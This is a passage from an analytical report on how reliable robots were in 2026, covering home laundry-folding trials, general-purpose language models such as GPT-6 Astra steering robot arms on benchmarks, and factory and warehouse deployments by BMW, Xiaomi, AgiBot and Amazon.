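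Of the seven failures, three involved T-shirts, two leggings, one a pair of pants and one a blouse. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would lie between about 98.2% and 99.6%. They were probably not independent, for the same reason as in Figure's trials. Sunday's tables sort the results by garment, starting position and bed sheet color but not by home, so a reader can't tell whether the seven failures were spread across many homes or came mostly from one.

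Sunday also measured the generalization gap directly. It gave models with different amounts of pretraining the same further training on its own robots, then tested them in familiar conditions and with new rooms, garments and starting positions:

| Share of pretraining data used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
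| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 50 attempts, so the 100% in the last row is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The model in the first row scored 96% in familiar conditions but was nearly useless elsewhere, so a high laboratory score alone does not show that a model will work in unfamiliar conditions.

The pretraining data came from people wearing sensor gloves built to resemble Memo's hands. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) reports that Sunday had sent the gloves to more than 2,000 paid contributors in about 500 homes. In a separate comparison, training on a carefully selected eighth of the data produced a success rate of 75.6%, compared with 64.1% for training on half of the data without that selection.

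Sunday reports that it gave each of four copies of the pretrained model one demonstration of a different folding technique, and that each copy then used its technique on a garment absent from that training. This is a promising sign that new techniques will take little training to teach, but Sunday says that one-off demonstrations are not enough for reliability. The remaining failures are rare cases that appear only after many runs, and the company has to find and correct them.

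These results bear on Ensslen's argument but don't quite refute it. ACT-2 learned largely by imitating people and did one chore in new homes with very few failures. But IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) describes a second stage of training in which Sunday's robots practiced by themselves and corrected their mistakes. Some of the reliability may come from that practice.

### Four towels against one shirt

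A 99.1% success rate beside Helix 2.5's 62% for towels makes Sunday look much further ahead than it is. One of Sunday's trials was a single garment. One of Figure's was four towels in a row, all of which had to reach the basket. Treating items as independent, as in the earlier calculation for toys, puts the two on the same footing:

| | Helix 2.5, towels | ACT-2, clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Items in one trial | 4 | 1 |
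| Success per trial | 62% | 99.1% |
| Success per item | about 89% | 99.1% |
| Success on four items in a row | 62% | about 96% |

ACT-2 still had a much lower failure rate, even though shirts are harder to fold than towels. It failed on about one garment in 112, while Helix 2.5 failed on about one towel in nine.

Time limits complicate the comparison. ACT-2 took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, and a tenth of its successful folds took longer than 3 minutes 14 seconds. If Figure's three-minute limit had applied to each garment, ACT-2's success rate would have fallen below 90%, close to Helix 2.5's rate per towel. If ACT-2 had instead been given 12 minutes for a batch of four garments, it would usually have finished in time, since four average garments take a little over nine minutes. Helix 2.5 appears to be faster, at about 80 seconds a towel in Figure's footage, though the difference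 may not matter to a householder who is out at work.

The robots also had different problems to solve. Memo rolls on wheels and raises itself on a telescoping spine, so it can't fall over the way a humanoid can, and its trials took place around a bed. The robot running Helix 2.5 had to walk through the room for two of its three chores. Sunday focused first on making one chore reliable. It is also training its model to vacuum, put away toys, fasten zippers and make coffee, but the company told Business Insider, in an interview that IT之家 summarizes, that these skills were not yet reliable enough to use.

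### Who chose the homes and the chores

The companies that built the robots ran all of these trials and chose the homes. Zhao said that Sunday had spent months testing ACT-2 in its employees' homes and in Airbnb rentals. Figure rented its 30 homes, all in one prosperous region, and the reporter from 极客公园 thought they looked like well-lit show homes. humanoid.guide praised Sunday for publishing more than almost any rival, but said the result would remain "self-graded homework" until someone outside the company could repeat it.

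The homes were still new to the robot. But employees' homes and short-term rentals are not a random sample of the places where people live, so the results may not apply to homes in general. Rentals tend to have less clutter than a house where a family has lived for ten years. Sunday did include some disturbances, such as blackout curtains, clothes knocked to the floor mid-fold and a child playing beside the robot.

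The choice of chores matters at least as much. Towels, bedding, clothes and most toys survive a fall, so a robot that failed in these trials could generally try again with the same objects. That would not be true of washing wine glasses or cooking. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report, explains why so many start-ups began with laundry. Ayanna Howard pointed out that a dropped garment usually comes to no harm. People can also bring the clothes to the robot, which then hardly needs to move around the house.

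In the autumn of 2026, Sunday moved its trials from homes it had arranged for testing to homes where customers used Memo themselves. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo worked in 20 households from the company's waiting list, without further training for each home. Over several weeks it completed 121 folding sessions and handled 1,860 garments, about 15 per session. At the success rate Sunday measured in July, Memo would fold a load of 15 without a failure about 87% of the time. Sunday's headline figure for these homes was the share of task time Memo worked without teleoperation, which was 99.8%.

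## Tests of general-purpose language models controlling robots

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose language model, unlike the models that Figure and Sunday took into homes. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, and promoted it mainly for coding and operating computers. Within days, people were using it to control robot arms without training it further for the robot or the task. In the most widely shared demonstration, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150. The model made five attempts before the picture looked good, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

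In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", but separate software had to produce every movement. Astra, by contrast, can specify where the robot's hand should go, so it competes directly with VLAs.

### How a language model steers a robot

机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) explains how Astra controls two real arms in a system set up by the start-up RoboCurve. At each step, Astra receives pictures from a camera above the table and one on each wrist, along with the current state of the arms. It outputs a target for each hand, consisting of three coordinates, three angles and a gripper setting. A standard inverse-kinematics program calculates the joint angles that will put the hand there. After the arms move, Astra receives new pictures and outputs the next target, so it can detect a missed grasp and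 try again.

Astra can also write code for the robot. In the experiments in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), it read the camera views and joint positions and wrote programs that called a low-level robot interface. After a successful attempt, it could write a summary to use in later attempts.

A VLA needs only a fraction of a second per prediction. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 15 seconds per prediction in one set of real-robot tests, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 10.1 seconds. Helix's fast network would issue about 2,000 sets of commands in 10.1 seconds. If a shirt slips while Astra is computing, the arm can't respond until the next prediction arrives.

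In one test, Astra directly controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, 50 times per simulated second. The simulation had to pause for each prediction, and 250 calls to the model produced about five seconds of walking.

Toloka, a company that sells training data, compared several ways of using Astra to control the same two-armed robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). In the harder test, the robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. It succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes when Astra wrote a conventional control program in advance, and in 90% when Astra steered it directly from the camera images. The program identified objects well but nearly always failed to pick up unusual shapes such as clamps, because it could handle only the cases it had been written for. Steering directly cost about $5 per attempt.

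The form of the commands also affects the results. *Claude plays robotics*, published in July 2026 by Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, tested language models at several levels of control, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. A later study of Astra compared such levels on RoboDojo, a demanding simulated benchmark. Astra succeeded in 9.7% of trials when it set joint angles, 15.6% when it set hand positions, and 18.1% when it told the hand to move a given distance in a given direction.

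### Blocks, puzzle pieces and knots

In RoboCurve's test of putting a red block in a bowl, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. Even with so few trials, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports a cost per run of $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Claude. If those figures apply to the block task, each success cost about $1 with Astra and $5.30 with Claude.

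Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot was much harder, and Astra succeeded in two of 20 trials. In many of the failures, it grasped the piece by its knob and carried it to the slot but could not make the last few millimeters of adjustment. The VLAs in Zhang and colleagues' trials failed in much the same way. Anthropic found a comparable weakness when Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog. The model was about 20 times as fast as the quickest human team on the tasks people had completed, but it struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

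Newer models have improved at tasks that involve physical contact. Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, has 16 tasks for a pair of real arms, with 30 trials of each. People label the steps, missed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. On picking up bread with tongs, the success rate rose from 10% to 90%. Although the arms have no sense of touch, GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects the benchmark to become too easy for models soon, but GPT-6.2 Astra still failed most attempts.

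Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, first and second as of November 23, ahead of every dedicated robot model. A 400-point lead on the index means odds of 10 to 1 that a model will outscore its rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0 by about 800 points, which means odds of about 100 to 1.

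A model can lead by a wide margin without being reliable, as with RoboArena's ratings. In RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, evidently including the failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

### A simulated humanoid at the dishwasher

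Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, began testing language models on real robot arms in October 2026. Its AA-Robotics benchmark has eight tasks, and the models needed about half an hour for each, far longer than a person would.

In November, Artificial Analysis added AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. According to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), for each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts in different scenes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details.

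| Model | Score, with partial credit | Complete successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only about a third of its attempts at the other six.

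The household tasks were among the hardest. Across all the models, 90 attempts ended with only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry attempt ended with any items in the washing machine. A model that can work out a sum and move the right beads may still be unable to put a plate in a rack. Figure's specialised Helix models have loaded a real dishwasher on video.

### What demonstrations and extra time add

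The most detailed study of GPT-6 Astra is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners. They tested the model on 12 simulated benchmarks and gave it two kinds of help.

Astra first studied the demonstrations that developers normally use to train VLAs. It then made a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and code for its own use. The researchers froze this package before testing and did not change the model's parameters. On all but one benchmark, they also allowed up to ten times the usual number of movements per attempt.

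With this help, Astra succeeded in more than 95% of trials on the LIBERO benchmarks and on SIMPLE, a set of tasks for humanoid robots. It scored 87.3% on DexJoCo, which tests dexterous hands, and 81.9% on RoboDojo. For LIBERO-PRO, which tests for memorization, Astra kept mostly written strategies and advice on recovering from mistakes, so replaying the demonstrations can't explain its score.

On four SIMPLE tasks, the demonstrations raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped less when the test tasks differed from them. On RoboDojo, the extra movements roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra often detected that something had gone wrong and tried another approach. On RoboLab, which provides no demonstrations, Astra outperformed the other listed models but had only moderate success.

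The extra attempts were very slow. One trial on the longest LIBERO tasks took nearly two hours and about nine million tokens, or roughly $9 by the researchers' rule of thumb. With the larger allowance, a RoboDojo trial took more than three hours on average. RoboDojo's usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, which took Astra an average of 55 minutes to compute. The simulator paused the scene while Astra computed.

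Retries failed when Astra misjudged the result or could not undo it. In one trial, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In another, a cup tipped over, and Astra stood it up and resumed pouring but could not recover the spilled liquid.

### The same model on real robots

SenseTime and its partners then tried Astra on eight real robot setups, from single arms to a humanoid. They gave it no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and, on some robots, where to grasp. Most trials had a one-hour limit. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome.

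| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three setups | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, so eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 24%. Even that would be far below the rate for rigid objects. No VLA ran the same trials, so the results can't show whether a specialised model would have done better.

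In one trial, a robot arm had to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera showed only the stem. Astra moved the robot's free arm until that arm's wrist camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. Teleoperated demonstrations rarely include this behavior because the operator usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera this way, so a policy trained on them has few examples to copy.

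Astra sometimes depended heavily on human preparation. With one pair of robot hands, it failed all three grasps, then succeeded in all three after people supplied ready-made grasping movements. Longer attempts also strained the hardware. One robot's torso overheated, which ended both attempts at collecting flowers, and another robot's finger joints stalled under load. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single manipulation trial lasted more than an hour.

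The researchers also built a simulated apartment where time kept passing while Astra computed. In one trial, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. In another, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit. A conventional benchmark would not have recorded this, because the door was shut by the end of the trial. These are only a few selected trials, but they show how a correct decision can fail because it comes too late.

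### The case for general models and the case for specialised ones

General-purpose models may supply the generalization that VLAs often lack, because they have learned about a wide range of objects and situations. Astra ran eight robot setups without being trained on any of them, according to the SenseTime report. Toropov found it much harder to teach a VLA to pick out an object by name than to use separate software for that. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement.

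Xu Huazhe, who founded a Chinese robotics start-up, tested Astra soon after its release. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that Astra could pick up chopsticks, turn them and hand them over. It could not push an object with them, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that Astra was good at recognising things and finding its way to them but weaker at predicting how objects respond to force. He described complex physical contact as the last area where specialised companies still had an advantage.

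Xu was right about where the model was weakest, but specialised companies' advantage there has already shrunk. SenseTime's researchers got GPT-6 Astra to fold cloth in some trials, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra could tie knots and handle a T-shirt. Such limits may not last long enough to protect a business. Zhu Zheng, another founder at the same conference, said specialised companies had one or two years to prove themselves.

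In 胡 (2026), *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？*, Wang Qian, the chief executive of X Square Robot, predicts that OpenAI will be able to add robot data to its general models but won't be able to run them on robots at a reasonable speed. Robots have limited power and computing capacity, and they have to respond in real time. Wang's company sells specialised models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence so far supports him on speed. GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat his company's best model in simulation, but the clock stopped while GPT-6 Astra computed, so its computing time didn't count.

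Wang also disputes that Astra learned to control robots without robot data. He says that OpenAI had bought large amounts of it and used some to train Astra. Playground's results are consistent with deliberate training of this kind. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were generally better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher on the index than its coding ability predicted, which makes its odds of beating any given rival about nine times higher than predicted. Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically for robots, though it says its public results can't establish the cause.

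If Wang and Playground are right, part of Astra's success has the same source as a VLA's, and the difference between general and specialised models is smaller than it looks. Wang argues that a general AI company that collects physical data, builds simulators and deals with hardware would be another robotics company. Such a company would still start with a model that has far more knowledge about the world.

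### Dividing the work

Many researchers and founders expect robots to use a general-purpose model to interpret the request, plan the steps and check the results, and a fast specialised model to handle the movement. HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, uses a version of this approach, in which Astra operates a Unitree G1 in an unfamiliar kitchen by choosing from a library of skills, so it does not have to compute every movement.

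SenseTime and its partners tested several ways to divide the work on RoboDojo, using Astra and a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned for the benchmark:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 moves without checks | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra checks every move π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
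| Astra checks up to four moves at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra studies demonstrations and checks π0.5's moves | 54.2% | 19.3 |

π0.5 did no better when Astra only gave it goals than when it worked alone. This supports the argument of Han Zheng, another Chinese robotics founder, in the article by 母 that a good plan is useless if the robot can't carry out the steps reliably. The gains came when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports a score of 48% on part of RoboDojo in a separate evaluation, which also combined Astra with π0.5.

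This division of labor should help most with mistakes in deciding what to do. A general model could have stopped Zhang and colleagues' robot from washing the dish when told to put the sponge in the pot. It could also detect a missed grasp and suggest a different approach.

Better planning would help much less with a plug that neither model can insert. Physical Intelligence is working on that problem through practice, according to 机器之心. Its general robot model can easily pick up a screwdriver, but needs further reinforcement learning on the robot to line it up quickly with a tiny screw. Better planning would not remove the need for that practice.

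Checking also takes time and money. The most successful arrangement used about seven times as many tokens as checking four moves at a time without demonstrations, and it still failed in almost half of its trials. Calling the general model only at important moments could save money, but the fast model would then have to detect those moments. The fast model would also have to control the robot by itself if the internet connection failed, since Astra is far too large to run on the robot. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil, for example, could not wait for the connection to return before deciding where to put the pan down.

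## Records from factories and warehouses

Employers can avoid many of these problems by giving a robot one job and arranging the workplace around it. Robots that handle objects have therefore built up their longest working records in factories and warehouses. Nearly all these records come from the robot's maker or the company using it. They usually give totals, such as parts moved or hours run, and seldom include how often a person had to step in.

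### Figure's robots at BMW

One of the best-documented humanoid deployments took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two of Figure's Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot welded them. The robots had to place each part within 5 millimeters of its target in a two-second movement.

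BMW Group confirms Figure's totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours, but says the project lasted ten months, while Figure says eleven. The robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Setup and testing presumably took much of the remaining time. If the total combines the two robots' hours, each worked about half as long.

The totals also give a rough measure of speed. The robots loaded three parts in each cycle, so they completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging 150 seconds each. Figure's requirement was 84 seconds. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the production line, working slowly or standing still after a fault, but the totals don't show how much time went to each.

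Figure published its targets for correct loading and for interventions, but not the rates its robots achieved. Its write-up mentions "every intervention logged", so people evidently had to step in. The forearm broke most often. It packs three joints and their electronics into a tight space that is hard to keep cool. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist. A better policy would not have prevented these breakdowns, which interrupt work just as a dropped part does.

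BMW chose the plant's body shop for the trial because it was already highly automated. Transport robots delivered almost all the material, and the staff were used to working with new machines. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) adds that the pilot led to revised safety plans with extra barriers and partitions, and to better 5G coverage in the hall. The robot had learned its movements in a test environment before it joined the line. Neither company's account gives how many people supervised the robots.

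In June 2026 BMW gave Figure 03 a less predictable job, described in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The parts may have shifted in transit, so the robot has to correct its movements as it goes. It can work for four to five hours on a charge, after which a second robot can take over, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW told the magazine that it was still validating the use and gathering experience, and gave no success rate.

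### Xiaomi's eight-hour shift

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, tests its humanoids in its own car factory and has published success rates. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes the first trial, in March 2026, in which two supervised robots spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts at a station where the line allowed 76 seconds per cycle. They succeeded 90.2% of the time. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 98% by July, one percentage point below that of human workers.

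If the robots kept to 76 seconds a cycle, a 90.2% success rate would mean a failure about every 13 minutes, and 98% would mean one about every hour. At the same pace, a person who succeeds 99% of the time would fail about once every two hours, so the one-point difference between 98% and 99% halves the number of failures.

The July rate is also hard to interpret. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* notes that Xiaomi did not specify how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error, or whether people stepped in or reworked parts. A three-hour test at this pace has about 140 cycles. If the July test was no longer than that, a 98% result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 94% to 99%.

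Xiaomi also reported success rates of 90% on two new jobs, folding empty parts bins and sorting side panels for the car's center console. The panels are long, soft plastic parts that bend when held and jam easily. 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, explains that when a panel won't go in, the robot senses the resistance, adjusts its posture and tries again, whereas a programmed robot would repeat the same movement. At that point, Xiaomi's evidence that the robot could keep working on the panels was an uninterrupted 15-minute video.

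Two Xiaomi humanoids sorted panels for eight hours in November, in a run the company announced on November 3 (凤凰网科技, *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营*, 2026). Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, wrote that the robots had met the station's needs for the whole day and corrected their own errors (中财网, *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地*, 2026).

According to 量子位, automated carts brought the panels in bins, and the robots slid them into narrow slots in a rack. When a panel jammed, the robot pulled it back a little, lined it up again and pushed it in. A smaller robot on wheels dealt with dropped parts. When one humanoid ran low on power, it went to charge while the other covered the station. Xiaomi had connected the robots to the factory's production software, so full carts left and empty ones arrived without anyone calling for them. 量子位 reports that a safety attendant stood by for the whole shift and never had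 to help.

A full shift without an intervention is a large advance on 15 minutes of video. But Xiaomi gave neither the number of panels sorted nor the success rate for the shift, according to the car news site Electrek (cited in Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). Because the robots could retry, they might have met the day's demand even if one panel in ten still jammed on the first try. Xiaomi's video runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, which makes retries hard to count.

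One eight-hour shift without interventions also leaves the intervention rate uncertain. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, a robot team that needs help every 2.7 hours on average could still complete such a shift. In March, Lei said that the robots' mean time between failures was steadily improving, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). That figure, measured over many shifts, would be better evidence of how often the robots need help than another eight-hour video.

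### Other runs in factories and laundries

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports an even better result from PIABOT Robotics, which says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at a Chinese electronics manufacturer without an error. That rules out a failure rate above about 0.13%, which is very good for a single task. At 285 tasks an hour, however, that rate would still mean a failure every 2.7 hours. This 2.7-hour limit is the same as for Xiaomi because both runs lasted eight hours.

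AgiBot also has a robot called the G2. In a company release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, AgiBot claims a success rate above 99.9%, up to 310 units an hour and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation. The two companies' robots share a name and work at a similar pace, so they may be the same model, and treating the results as independent would be unwise. AgiBot puts lost time at less than 4%, or up to about five and a half hours out of 140. It describes human intervention as "minimal" but gives no figure.

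China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) dates AgiBot's six-day run in the Nanchang tablet factory to June 23–28. Eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved the products, with positioning accurate to within a millimeter. The first station took about four months to get running, and AgiBot says later copies took one to two weeks each.

Cloth is harder to handle consistently. Aitu, a company in Zhejiang province that automates sewing, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing machines. It told Xinhua that the robots separate the pieces successfully 97% of the time, but that figure covers only one category of product in one type of fabric. More than 98% of the resulting sewing met quality standards. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compared handling fabric to "picking up tofu", because too much force deforms it and too little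 fails to hold it. He said the robots could do individual steps well but could not run a whole production process without people.

The California start-up Dyna Robotics reported a 24-hour run in which its robot folded napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. The robot could fail without needing an intervention because a badly folded napkin does not stop it from starting the next one, but someone may still have to refold six napkins in every thousand. Dyna later reported folding more than 200,000 towels in three months, or about 2,200 a day. This is much better evidence of sustained use than a one-day test, though it doesn't include a failure rate.

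CATL, the Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. GPT-6 Astra, which had no training for the job, failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug. CATL's result suggests that specialised preparation can overcome this kind of difficulty at a fixed station, although the 99% is the company's own figure.

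The evidence is thinner for two of the best-known American humanoids. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The contract is a good sign, but the total doesn't show how many robots did the work or how often they needed help. Tesla has the advantage of owning the factories where it wants to use Optimus, but 辛 reports that Elon Musk conceded in January 2026 that the robot could not yet do genuinely useful production work.

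### Warehouse machines built for one job

The robots with the strongest records look nothing like people. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed informally estimated that such robots, already in commercial use in warehouses, are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. One is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items from fabric shelves and stows new ones. Another is Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers and appears to do so faster than people. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

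In *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's engineers describe the stowing system they built. It uses several learned models to see the shelves and predict which movements will work, rather than a single foundation model that turns images and instructions into movements. A person first checks each item for damage, sets aside anything the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One person does this for three robot cells.

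Each cell holds up to 32 items in a rack. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin and which waiting item would fit. One machine turns the item to the right angle, and another pulls aside the elastic bands that keep the bin's contents from falling out. The main arm then pushes the items already in the bin to one side with a thin aluminum plank. Its gripper has a small conveyor belt on each side, so it can feed the new item into the gap without dropping it.

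The engineers divided the job this way partly because specialised machines are more reliable. They also designed the system to fail in ways that do little harm. The machine that turns the items needs a success rate of only 98%, because it can try again. If it still fails, the item goes back to the rack or to a person. If the arm can't make enough room in a bin, it loses a few seconds and the item returns to the rack. Dropping or damaging an item is much worse than either of these failures.

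Hudson and colleagues report more than 500,000 robotic stows in one large warehouse. One robot cell would need about 1,700 hours to do that many at the design speed of 300 an hour. They aimed to have robots stow 80% of the warehouse's items, running more than 20 hours a day, with people handling the rest. Workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, or about half a million times every 19 minutes.

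Vulcan works in an area closed to people, but it is not strictly unsupervised, because someone has to be available when it calls for help with an item it can't handle.

### Robots shipped, robots installed and hours worked

Companies often announce how many robots they have made or shipped without making clear how many are doing a job. AgiBot had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026 and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 during the year, according to China Daily. In the same article, its evidence of production work was the run with eight robots. The other robots could be in laboratories, showrooms or training centers as well as factories. Zhan Kun, an AgiBot vice-president, told the newspaper that the main obstacle to wider commercial use was now finding enough profitable jobs for the robots, rather than making them.

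Readers can also mistake plans for installations. In Koetsier's (2026) interview, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, the president of Hexagon Robotics discusses a plan that could eventually put 1,000 of its AEON humanoids to work for the parts maker Schaeffler. BMW Blog reports that the goal at BMW's Leipzig plant was to have two AEONs in full production by the end of 2026.

Installed robots may not work many hours. A training center in Cixi, Zhejiang, has 40 robots and expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day when it is fully running, or a little over two hours per robot. A reported "shift" can also be much shorter than a normal working day. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) describes AgiBot robots completing "two full logistics shifts" and moving more than 800 boxes in each during a three-hour livestream.

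For four of the factory runs, the companies or the press gave both the number of robots and the time worked:

| Run | Robots | Time worked | Interventions | People standing by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal parts at BMW | 2 | About 1,250 hours | Some, number not given | Not stated |
| Xiaomi, sorting side panels | 2 | 8 hours | None | Safety attendant |
| AgiBot, handling tablets in Nanchang | 8 | 6 days | Not stated | Not stated |
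| PIABOT, electronics | 1 | 8 hours | Not stated, but no errors | Not stated |

None of the four includes a figure for unsupervised hours. Xiaomi's run had none, because the attendant was there throughout.

China's government wants the country to be able to deploy roughly 10,000 humanoids and similar robots by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua. That target can be met without 10,000 robots at work, and AgiBot alone had already made more than 10,000 by June. The four runs in the table used 13 robots in total. Many others are surely working in Chinese factories, but without published hours and interventions there is no way to tell how much they accomplish or how much help they need.

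Conventional industrial robots are far more common. About five million were in use worldwide in 2025, so 10,000 new robots would add 0.2%. China has the most, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from the Berlin research institute MERICS. Most conventional robots repeat programmed movements and need each part to be in the right place. A humanoid at a fixed station competes mainly with these robots, which have been reliable for decades.

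### Why narrow stations work

A fixed station removes most of the variation that caused trouble in laboratory trials. Racks and fixtures keep the parts in nearly the same position, and the robot's viewing angle and the lighting hardly change. The policy therefore has to handle only a small range of frequently repeated situations.

Repetition also helps engineers find and fix faults. Xiaomi's nut station runs about 47 cycles an hour, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cycles appears about every 21 hours of operation. Engineers can study it, collect more data and test a correction within days. A household robot that makes one bed a day would take almost three years to complete 1,000 attempts, although a company with many robots could combine their data.

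The remaining failures cost less when staff are nearby, because a worker can free a jammed part in seconds and go back to another job. A robot that needs help once an hour may therefore still save money. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, even though it does only one step of the process. On a line making seat-belt parts, PIABOT's robot cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Lou told Xinhua that garment factories were losing workers much faster than robots were replacing them, so even limited help would be welcome.

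Success at a single station doesn't by itself justify using a humanoid. Koetsier remarked to Arnaud Robert, Hexagon's president, that a robot doing one job in one spot is basically ordinary automation. Robert replied that a humanoid is worth using if it moves between jobs as demand changes, or if its job combines handling objects with carrying them from place to place. At BMW, Hexagon's AEON picks up a spoiler on one line and carries it about a hundred feet to another. Lei Jun similarly argues that Xiaomi's robots can change stations without hardware changes.

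### Starting work in an unfamiliar place

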